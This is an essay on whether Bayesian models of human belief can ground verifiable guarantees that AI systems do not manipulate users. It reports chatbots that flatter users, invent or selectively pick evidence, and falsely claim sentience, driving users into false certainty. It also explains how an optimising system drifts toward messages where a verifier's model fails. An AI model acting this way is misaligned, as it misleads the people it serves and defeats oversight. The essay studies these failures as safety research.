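# Bayesian Models of Human Belief Updating as a Basis for Guarantees Against AI Manipulation

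## What does a guarantee against manipulation assume about people?

Bayesian models of belief updating describe a person as holding probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule whenever evidence arrives. Cognitive scientists use these models to explain how people learn and reason, and economists use them to work out what one party gains by choosing what another party gets to know. The models may also be useful in AI safety. Some researchers want AI systems to carry mathematical guarantees as strict as the certification that regulators demand for aircraft and medical devices, and people would like these guarantees to cover manipulation. Proving that a system's outputs will not manipulate its users requires an explicit model of how users change their minds, and the Bayesian model is the best-developed candidate.

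### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general design for systems with such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot provide a guarantee because testers miss things. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Their design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification and returns a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

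In the formal version, the world model is a function m that takes the current state s of the world and the system's action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the system will observe. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of system and world model. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system passes if the value is in a permissible range.

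Suppose the action is a sentence that a person reads on a screen. The person is part of s, and their reaction is part of what m returns. Everything the verifier proves is then about the person as modeled in m. The mathematics does not show that m describes the real person accurately, so somebody has to establish that by other means, which for human beliefs mostly means experiments.

Some requirements can be checked without a model of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that relations between inputs and outputs can be verified even without a world model. For example, a program can check the requirement "The assistant never quotes a price that is missing from the price list" by comparing the text with the list, regardless of who reads the text. An *effect-based specification* is a requirement on what the outputs do to people. Suppose an assistant truthfully says, "This fund has beaten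 the market three years running." A reader who knows that companies advertise whichever of their funds happened to do well will hardly react, but a newcomer may move her savings. Because the text is the same in both cases, inspecting it can't show whether the assistant meets the requirement "The assistant never leads a user into a false belief about a fund's prospects." That also depends on the user.

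A rule about the text a system produces, rather than the text's effects on people, is a proxy for what we care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies which track harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises against them (Goodhart's law). For example, a ban on false statements is a proxy for a ban on misleading people. A system trained to sell can comply perfectly with the ban on false statements and still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make.

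The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Formalising this robustly would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but it is difficult to extract beliefs reliably from a black box. An appendix sketches a definition under which an event harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. To apply this definition to a message, a verifier must work out what the same person would have done after a different message. Records of past conversations don't show this, so the verifier needs a model of how the person's beliefs would change.

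### What a Bayesian observer model contains

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the belief before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is the belief after seeing it. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

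A buyer asks an assistant about a used car that she thinks has a 25% chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 3. The assistant tells her that the last inspection found nothing wrong. She thinks she would hear this for 90% of sound cars and 30% of faulty ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. She multiplies her odds by 3 and gets 1 to 1, so she now thinks the car has a 50% chance of being sound.

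A *Bayesian observer model* is a model of a person who revises beliefs in this way. The modeller has to specify four things: the hypotheses the person considers (here only two), the prior over them, the likelihood of every possible message, and a rule that leads from belief to choice. The likelihoods depend on how the person thinks the *sender* (the party that chooses what to say) picks messages. If our buyer suspects that the assistant passes on only the good inspections, she should give the same sentence a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. If her rule is to buy when she thinks the car is more than 60% likely to be sound, the report has changed her belief a lot without changing what she does.

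With these four things in place, a claim about influence can be checked by arithmetic. Suppose the specification forbids any single message that would get this buyer to take a faulty car. She buys at odds above 3 to 2 and starts from 1 to 3, so only a message with a likelihood ratio above 4.5 could do it. A verifier that can list every message the assistant could send, and the ratio the buyer attaches to each, can determine whether any of them would break the rule. It can also determine that a guarantee covering single messages need not cover a conversation. Two independent reports with a ratio of 3 each are individually allowed, but together their ratios multiply to 9, which raises her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and she buys.

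The Bayesian observer is attractive as part of a world model because its assumptions are few, people can read and dispute them, and they lead to definite conclusions. The model also gives a natural starting point for defining manipulation, as influence that would not have affected a Bayesian, though whether that definition is right is a separate question. The arithmetic is not evidence that buyers think this way.

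### Sets of possible people

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings developers cannot inspect. At level 2, machine learning generates explicit causal models, which researchers can test by checking whether the generator gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed. Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

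A Bayesian observer that psychologists have written out and checked fits level 3, while a neural network trained to predict people's reactions fits level 1. One system can mix levels. The paper's example has level 5 rigour for its sensors and something weaker for its dealings with people, since nobody will reach level 5 for social phenomena.

The paper calls it "dubious to presuppose" that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, not least because such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. According to the paper, there will probably be a fundamental trade-off in some cases between how well experts can understand a model and how well it predicts behaviour.

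Their solution is *nondeterminism*, in the technical sense they borrow from automata theory. A *nondeterministic human model* lists a set of possible behaviours for each person and assigns no probabilities to them. Nondeterminism is therefore different from randomness, although any behaviour in the set may itself involve chance. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This handles what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where we know what might happen but have no basis for saying how likely it is. The model stays readable, and it no longer has to predict which behaviour a given person will show, as long as the set includes it.

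The car example shows the drawback of this approach. Suppose we know only that the buyer's prior odds are between 1 to 9 and even, and that she would give the inspection report a ratio between 1 and 5. The verifier must consider the most optimistic and credulous buyer in this set, who starts at even odds, multiplies by 5, arrives at 83% and buys. The report therefore fails the specification, although it may be true and most buyers in the set would have been glad to have it. A message would pass only if no buyer in the set gave it a ratio above 1.5, and a message that weak is hardly worth sending.

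A guarantee must hold for every behaviour that the model allows, so allowing more behaviours can only reduce what we can prove. If we allow every conceivable behaviour, we include a buyer who buys whatever the assistant says and one who buys if it says nothing, so no claim about purchases holds for all of these behaviours. A useful set of behaviours has to lie somewhere between one idealised Bayesian and all conceivable people, and choosing it requires knowing how real people depart from Bayes' rule and by how much.

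### Does the difficulty only move?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, says that advocates of a world model, a specification and a verifier have taken the problem and "just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough, and at that point he would prefer that they do threat modelling directly, by writing down what they are afraid of and why it would or would not happen.

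Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He observes that engineers obtained a guarantee for the onboard software of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but that it did not cover the physical landing. He expects no "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform". Manipulation is a close parallel, since we can hope for proofs about the text but not about its effect on the reader.

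Nora Ammann, one of the contributors to the original paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She grants that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model can set an upper bound of 50 degrees on a machine's temperature without predicting the temperature. If the machine does stay below 50, everything one proves from that bound is true of the machine. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. A similar claim about belief change might be that no message from a certain class ever multiplies a reader's odds by more than 5. This can be true of all readers even if most of them barely change their beliefs, and a proof can rest on it without predicting how any particular reader will respond.

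I take this to be a good answer to the complaint that models are never exact.

It is an open question whether anyone can find a bound on persuasion that is both true of people and tight enough to be useful. Ammann suggests that one could guarantee a virus will not infect humans by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting anything that might get in. This check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. A check based on a persuasion bound loose enough to be safe would likewise reject some good advice.

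Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They say, fairly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This second argument is weaker for manipulation than for an attack on a power grid, because a verifier has to cover every approach and every person in scope, while a manipulator needs only one approach that works on one person and may find it by trial and error.

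Ammann herself does not expect the method to reach this far. She thinks it suits domains with a solid scientific basis and is poorly suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that do not average out. She does not consider it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Yet in the same reply she gives the ability of AI systems to "model and exploit human psychology" as one reason people may need protection from direct contact with them. A commenter under her reply asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

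Another commenter reconstructed an answer from her remarks on hidden messages. If the system must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can either give that solution or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit. One then assumes that people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, and limits the number of uses. The commenter conceded that nobody knows good values for N. A deeper difficulty is that bits measure how many different messages a sender could have sent, and a single bit can still change a belief completely. A smoke alarm has only two states, and it can take a sleeper from near certainty that the house is safe to near certainty that it is on fire.

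The funded work has meanwhile moved to other problems. Ammann now directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA (2025) said the programme had turned towards securing critical computer systems partly because it needed to have an impact sooner. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann names cybersecurity as the initial focus and lists possible applications from operating systems to epidemiology, but not chatbots or persuasion. The programme still aims to develop a modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. That language might one day be able to express a nondeterministic human model, though somebody else will have to specify what the model contains.

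### Average fit and worst-case cover

Whether a model of belief change is good enough depends on what it is for. A model might predict that each of a thousand messages about a false claim will leave a reader 30% confident that the claim is true. If the model is exactly right about 999 of them but the remaining one leaves readers 90% confident, its average error is 0.06 percentage points, which would be very small for a psychological model. A sender who picks messages at random will send the exception about once in a thousand tries, but a sender who picks the most persuasive message will send it every time, and the model will be wrong by 60 points each time.

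A cruder model that overstates the effect of every message by 10 points would have an average error more than 160 times larger. But it would be a much better basis for a guarantee, because if readers in the model never exceed 50% confidence, real readers never do either.

The same distinction applies to a calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a hundred messages, this lower bound is about 37% for an error rate of 1% and about 90% for an error rate of 0.1%. But ε here is the error rate on the messages the system actually sends, while experimenters measure error on messages they chose themselves. A system that optimises for influence will drift towards messages where the model fails.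 Training that rewards agreement or sales is enough to cause this, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

A Bayesian model of people can fail in two ways. It can predict the average reaction badly, though it may still support a guarantee if its errors are bounded or on the cautious side. It can also leave out a route by which messages change beliefs or choices. This is more damaging because an optimising sender would find that route, so a guarantee may fail completely even if the model fits most of the data. Such routes may show up in experiments where people respond to messages that carry no evidence and that a Bayesian observer would therefore ignore.

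## How far can a perfectly Bayesian listener be led?

Even if people updated their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, a sender with a stake in their choices could influence them without lying. Economists have worked out by how much, and a verifier could use their result to bound this influence, provided that the receivers know how the sender picks its messages.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who cares only about convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he decided, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

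If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and clears the rest. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get the incriminating result. The judge knows that a defendant with this result is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

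The judge has reasoned correctly, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Yet the investigation has not made her verdicts more accurate overall. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she is still right about 70, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions.

A policy for choosing messages, which economists call a signal, fixes how probable each message is in each state of the world, and therefore how often the receiver will end up with each posterior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if its average equals the prior. In the example, the judge ends at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. A correctly informed Bayesian's posteriors always satisfy this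 condition, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would have reason to be more confident already.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so a sender can produce any spread of posteriors that averages out to the prior. If a message is to arrive with overall probability τ and leave the receiver assigning probability μ(ω) to state ω, the sender must send it in state ω with probability μ(ω) × τ / μ₀(ω), where μ₀ is the prior. The sender therefore reports the incriminating result with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for the guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for the innocent.

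One can find the best policy by plotting the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. If a policy splits the prior into two posteriors, a straight line joins the two corresponding points on the graph, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height of that line at the prior. The most he can get is therefore the height, at the prior, of the *concavification*, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below the graph. For the prosecutor, this function equals 2μ for beliefs μ up to 0.5 and 1 for higher beliefs, so a prior of 0.3 gives him at most 0.6. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency worried that American negotiating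 tactics might reveal the nature of the American arsenal to the Russians.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps at a threshold. If his reward rose in proportion to her belief, its graph would be a straight line and therefore its own concavification, so no investigation could raise his average reward.

### Two limits on persuasion

The same construction works for any prior p and any higher threshold q, and the concavification then has the height p/q. Kamenica and Gentzkow do not state this as a general limit, but it follows from Bayes plausibility in one step. Let r be the probability that the receiver ends up with a belief of at least q. Those cases alone contribute at least r × q to her average posterior, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero. Since the average is p, r × q cannot exceed p:

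chance of raising a belief from p to at least q ≤ p/q

If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases. Those convicted would be all the guilty defendants and about 5% of the innocent ones.

This limit covers true and false hypotheses together. A guarantee against deception needs a limit that applies when the hypothesis is false, and that limit should cover whole conversations. The next derivation is not in Kamenica and Gentzkow either, but the general result is known in probability theory as Ville's inequality.

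If the receiver starts out thinking a false hypothesis is 50% likely, the chance that she ever becomes 99% confident of it is at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long the conversation lasts and however cleverly the sender adapts to her replies. To reach 99%, her odds must rise from 1:1 to at least 99:1. By Bayes' rule, any conversation that first brings her to that point is therefore at least 99 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probabilities of all such conversations add up to at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so they add up to at most 1/99 if it is false.

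In general, the limit is her prior odds divided by the threshold odds. The car buyer from the previous section starts at 1 to 3 and buys above 3 to 2, so no assistant could sell her more than 2/9, or 22%, of the faulty cars she asks about. This holds even if her prior is badly wrong about the cars on the market, since the derivation uses only her starting odds and the likelihoods. The p/q limit is less robust because it describes real frequencies only if the prior is accurate.

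Both limits would be valuable to a verifier because it would need to know only the buyer's starting belief and her threshold, whereas in the previous section it had to list every message and the ratio she attached to it. The limits are tight for extreme beliefs but loose for mild ones. The prosecutor stays within them while getting 43% of innocent defendants convicted.

### The receiver has to know the policy

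As Kamenica describes the model, the sender chooses a policy and the receiver observes it. Chance then determines the state of the world and then the message, and the receiver sees the message and acts. Neither limit holds if the receiver does not observe the policy.

Suppose that the prosecutor secretly repeats each test until it incriminates the defendant, and reports only the last result. The judge still assumes that just 3/7 of innocent people would produce such a result. She sees one in every case, so she raises her probability of guilt to 50% each time and convicts all 100 defendants. Her average posterior is 50%, although only 30% are guilty. If the prosecutor brings her six such results about one defendant and she assumes they are independent, her probability that the defendant is guilty rises to 98.6%. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but with a *misspecified likelihood*, a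 wrong assumption about how the sender chose the messages she sees.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their sender gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game, including games in which he may lie freely or withhold what he knows. His gain is therefore an upper bound on what senders who cannot commit to a policy can gain. But the receiver correctly anticipates the sender's strategy in those games too, so the bound does not cover receivers who are mistaken about that strategy.

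Institutions sometimes make the policy visible. Schools publish how they grade, and drug companies must register the design of a trial before they run it. A chatbot's user sees the reply but learns little from it about the training that led the chatbot to choose it over others. She could compensate by assuming the worst about sources with a stake in what she believes, though experiments would have to test whether real people do this.

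### Bayesian users and agreeable chatbots

A chatbot can choose its messages by agreeing with whoever is talking to it, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how this affects a perfect Bayesian. They wanted to explain cases such as that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, believed he was trapped in a false universe. One project has documented almost 300 such cases.

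In the simulation, a user wants to know which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is always "safe". Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
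3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The user starts at 50% and talks with the bot for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood at some point. They first modeled a naive user, who assumes the bot is always impartial, so her likelihoods are correct only if π is 0.

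At π = 0, false certainty was very rare, as the 1/99 limit requires. In their settings, each report has a likelihood ratio of 3/2, so the user passes 99% confidence in the falsehood when she has seen 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial bot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^12, or just under 0.8%.

The rate rose with π and was significantly above this baseline even when the bot was sycophantic only one time in ten. It reached 0.5 at π = 1, when the bot is always sycophantic. Such a bot's reports contain no information about vaccines, and the user ends up certain of whichever side she leaned towards early on. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π at 50% to 70% for leading models, though only as an order of magnitude.

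A second bot invented its reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also produced false certainty, but significantly less often than the first at every π above 0. Agreeing with the user therefore adds to the damage done by invented reports, because each report strengthens an opinion that the user is then more likely to repeat.

Forbidding the bot to invent evidence only partly solves the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. False certainty became less common, but it still increased with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.1 upward. The reason can be calculated from their settings. When the user voices the falsehood, an impartial bot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the falsehood,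 which happens 64% of the time. If π is above about 42%, a user who is already convinced of the falsehood will on average see more evidence for it than against it, even though all the evidence is true. With ten pieces to choose from instead of two, the truthful sycophant could find supporting evidence 99% of the time.

### What an informed user gains

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues told the user everything about the bot's method except the value of π, which she initially thought equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She then updated her beliefs about vaccines and about the bot together. On average, these users learned how sycophantic their bot was, and false certainty became much rarer. Its rate stayed significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards because the flattery was frequent enough for users to notice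 quickly and discount.

When the researchers combined the two remedies, the rate was still significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The truthful bot was more effective against informed users than the bots that invented information. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true information is harder to detect statistically than inventing it.

The 1/99 limit holds for a user with correct likelihoods, but only on average over her prior about the bot. The derivation adds up the probabilities she assigns to conversations, which she calculates by averaging over all values of π. If bots in the world were as varied as she expects, at most one informed user in 99 would become certain of the falsehood. The rate can be higher for one particular bot, as long as it is lower for others.

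The same reasoning, which Chandra and colleagues do not pursue, shows how much a warning has to achieve. Suppose a user gives probability w to the policy her bot actually follows. That policy contributes w times its own rate of false certainty to the average, which is at most 1/99, so the policy's rate is at most 1/(99w). A user who gives the true policy a 10% chance has at most about a 10% risk of false certainty. At 1%, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. The naive user gives a sycophantic policy no chance, so the argument sets no limit for her. A guarantee built on this argument would therefore need evidence that users take the system's actual policy seriously as a possibility, even if it is much subtler than flattery.

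Chandra and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how robust people can be. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who hardly reacts to anything a chatbot says violates Bayes' rule but is safer than the simulated user. Experiments are again needed to find out how persuasion works on people who depart from the rule in other ways, such as by neglecting base rates. The simulation does show that good reasoning is not sufficient protection. It doesn't estimate how often real users are affected, since the researchers chose the settings arbitrarily and the simulated user gets information only from the bot.

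Records of real cases partly match the simulation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Using a language model to label the messages, they found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of those sent by the chatbots. Because all 19 people reported harm, this figure cannot show that sycophancy was more common in their conversations than in ordinary ones. The logs also contain much that the simulation omits. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Length matters even in the Bayesian model, because a user with misspecified likelihoods multiplies in another wrong ratio with every message.

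### Confidence without discovery

A chatbot can have this effect just by offering typical examples of whatever the user has proposed, even if it doesn't pick the most flattering evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models such a chatbot. The user draws a hypothesis h* from her current beliefs and states it. If an unbiased chatbot responded with data from the real world, her beliefs would converge on the truth over many rounds, provided the truth is among the hypotheses she considers. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws its data from p(d | h*), the distribution she would see if h* were true, and she updates as if the data came from the real world.

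Batista and Griffiths prove that her expected posterior for every hypothesis then equals her current belief, because the chatbot produces each piece of data exactly as often as she expects to see it, whatever the world is like. A population of such users makes no progress toward the truth on average, but each user becomes more certain as the confirmations accumulate.

After enough rounds, about half of the users who start at 50% on a false hypothesis become almost certain of it. That share is within the p/q limit of 0.5/0.99, or just over half, but far above the 1/99 limit. Beliefs still average out to the prior, but they no longer depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

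To test whether people respond this way, Batista and Griffiths ran an online experiment with 557 participants. They adapted a classic task in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the other two.

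All the agents were supposed to give sequences that obeyed the rule, but their other instructions differed. For a participant who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming agent might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Another agent worked through a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of what the participant said. A default agent had no instructions about choosing sequences, and an agreeable one had instructions to praise the participant's thinking.

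| Agent | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not given in the text |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants with random sequences discovered the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (p < .001), though this comparison was exploratory. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming agent and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming agent.

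Other results are weaker. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that the confirming agent would lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not significant. The default agent did lead to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but only barely, on a one-sided test (p = .043). The default and confirming agents did not differ significantly in discoveries or in confidence. Batista and Griffiths go further and call the two equivalent, but for discoveries they counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalence, which is about twice the gap between the confirming and disconfirming agents.

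Participants also dropped out unevenly. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences and only 1.8% of those with the confirming agent. If mostly stumped people dropped out, the 29.5% discovery rate for random sequences is too high. But the dropouts are unlikely to explain the main result. Even if 16.1% of the random-sequence group also gave no final hypothesis and all of them were counted as failures, the discovery rate would still be about 25%, four times that of the default chatbot.

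The experiment supports the claim that evidence selected to fit a person's hypothesis makes them more confident without helping them find the truth. It is much weaker evidence that people are Bayesian, because Batista and Griffiths did not calculate how confident a Bayesian should have been after each sequence, and someone who only counted confirmations would have produced the same pattern. They also did not test whether participants would have discounted the confirming sequences if warned how the agent chose them, since the conditions differed only in the agents' instructions.

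## Is manipulation the same as causing a departure from Bayes' rule?

One definition a verifier could apply is that influence is manipulative to the degree that the belief it produces differs from the one an ideal Bayesian with the same prior and evidence would reach. For a yes-or-no question, the degree is |q − b|, where q is the person's probability after the message and b is the ideal Bayesian's. The car buyer from the first section started at 25%, and a clean inspection report should take her to 50%. If the assistant adds a photograph of a laughing family in a convertible and she ends up at 70%, the degree is 20 percentage points.

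Experimenters can in principle measure manipulation under this definition by asking people for their priors, likelihoods and final beliefs. The definition also separates argument from trickery, because a good argument changes the ideal Bayesian's beliefs too, while the photograph changes only the buyer's. And it doesn't depend on what the system intends. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives two reasons for leaving intentions out. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all, and a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of its internal states.

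However, some manipulation causes no departure from Bayes' rule, and some helpful explanations cause a large one.

### Manipulation without a departure

One of Tarsney's examples is a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group. Every report is true, but viewers conclude that the group commits crimes unusually often. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the population, and a viewer thinks it equally likely that its members offend at the average rate or at twice that rate. If she assumes that the channel picks crimes at random, she expects the group to account for 10% of reported crimes in the first case and 18% in the second, so each report about the group has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. After ten such reports, she is more than 99% confident of the higher rate. She has followed Bayes' rule exactly, so the degree of manipulation is zero. But the channel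 would have shown her the same ten reports in either case, so she has learned nothing about the group's crime rate. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot in the previous section misled its users in the same way.

A manipulator can also influence what a person remembers. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models a Bayesian who decides using the signals she can recall, and a manipulator who makes signals favouring one side easier to recall. She allows for this, so if no signal comes to mind, she lowers her probability for the favoured side below 50%, because she would probably have recalled a supporting signal if she had one. Her average posterior therefore stays the same, but strong beliefs in the manipulator's favour become more common. She follows Bayes' rule if her evidence is only the signals she recalls, but departs from it if her evidence includes every signal she has received.

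A third case comes from a comment on the forum post *How much can value learning be disentangled*. A gambler can play one of two slot machines. She expects the first to pay 1 on average and the second to pay 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but chooses the better one, the second. Somebody then shows her a long, accurate record of payouts from the second machine. She correctly learns that it pays about 2/3, still expects 1 from the first machine, and switches to the first. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she earns 1/6 less per play on average. The commenter argued that this should count as manipulation if the informant did it intentionally.

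### Help that counts as a departure

A doctor gives a smoker the statistics on lung disease. An ideal Bayesian with the smoker's prior would raise the probability that he will fall ill from 10% to 40%, but the smoker raises it only to 15%. The doctor then vividly describes how the disease progressed in one of her patients. This adds no evidence about the smoker's risk, but it makes him take the statistics more seriously, and he moves to 35%.

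If a verifier scores the whole conversation, the degree of manipulation is 5 points. It would have been 25 if the doctor had stopped after the statistics, so a dry leaflet that people ignore would count as more manipulative than a good explanation. If the verifier scores the story as a separate message, an ideal Bayesian who starts at 15% stays there, and the doctor has manipulated her patient by 20 points. The score therefore depends on how the verifier divides the conversation into messages.

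The definition can also count helpful simplification as manipulation. Suppose a mechanic reads a forty-page report on a car and tells a novice, "The gearbox is failing." An ideal Bayesian would allow for the fact that mechanics leave out qualifications, and might stop at 80% confidence. The novice doesn't allow for this and goes to 95%, which counts as 15 points of manipulation, even though she would have understood nothing from the full report. The definition can't be applied to mathematical proofs at all. A strict Bayesian already assigns probability 1 to every theorem, so no ideal Bayesian shares the prior of a student who is unsure whether a theorem is true.

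*How much can value learning be disentangled* denies that there is any boundary between manipulation and explanation, but grants that extreme manipulation is different and that ruling it out may help. The examples of the doctor and the news channel support that concession, because the two are easy to tell apart even though distance from an ideal Bayesian does not distinguish them.

### Which repairs work?

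One could compare the person's belief with the truth. If the group offends at the average rate, the news channel now fails the test. But honest evidence sometimes misleads by chance. The buyer estimates that 30% of faulty cars get a clean inspection report, and an assistant that passed on such a report in good faith would count as manipulating her. The informant still passes, because the gambler's beliefs moved towards the truth.

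Tarsney objects that a truth standard invites paternalism. A system that must leave people with true or well-supported beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people who overreact to such evidence keep their correct belief that vaccines are generally safe. In practice, developers or regulators would also have to decide what is true in disputed cases.

A better repair gives the ideal Bayesian the correct likelihoods, so that the person's belief is compared with what she would believe if she fully understood how the sender chooses its messages. By this standard, the news viewer should have stayed at 50%, and the channel has manipulated her by almost 50 percentage points. The test still does not count the prosecutor who openly designs his investigation as manipulative, which is defensible because the judge knows how he obtained his result and is right as often as before.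 A verifier can also apply this test to an AI system by running the system many times in simulated situations where the facts differ and counting how often each message appears. This requires a model that generates realistic situations, and the test does not resolve the cases of the doctor, the mechanic or the gambler.

The doctor's case requires a different change, counting only movement *away* from the benchmark. Her story moved the patient from 25 points below the Bayesian belief to 5 points below it, so it no longer counts against her. The mechanic also passes, provided the novice began more than 15 points from the benchmark.

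Tarsney builds this idea into his own definition, with a benchmark that does not involve Bayes' rule. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, where she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. If she starts at 30% and would endorse 60%, a message that takes her to 80% is not deceptive, because she ends up closer to 60% than she began, but one that takes her to 95% is. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that, under semi-ideal conditions, she would consider worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. By this definition, the gambler's informant is manipulative, as long as payout records for both machines are available.

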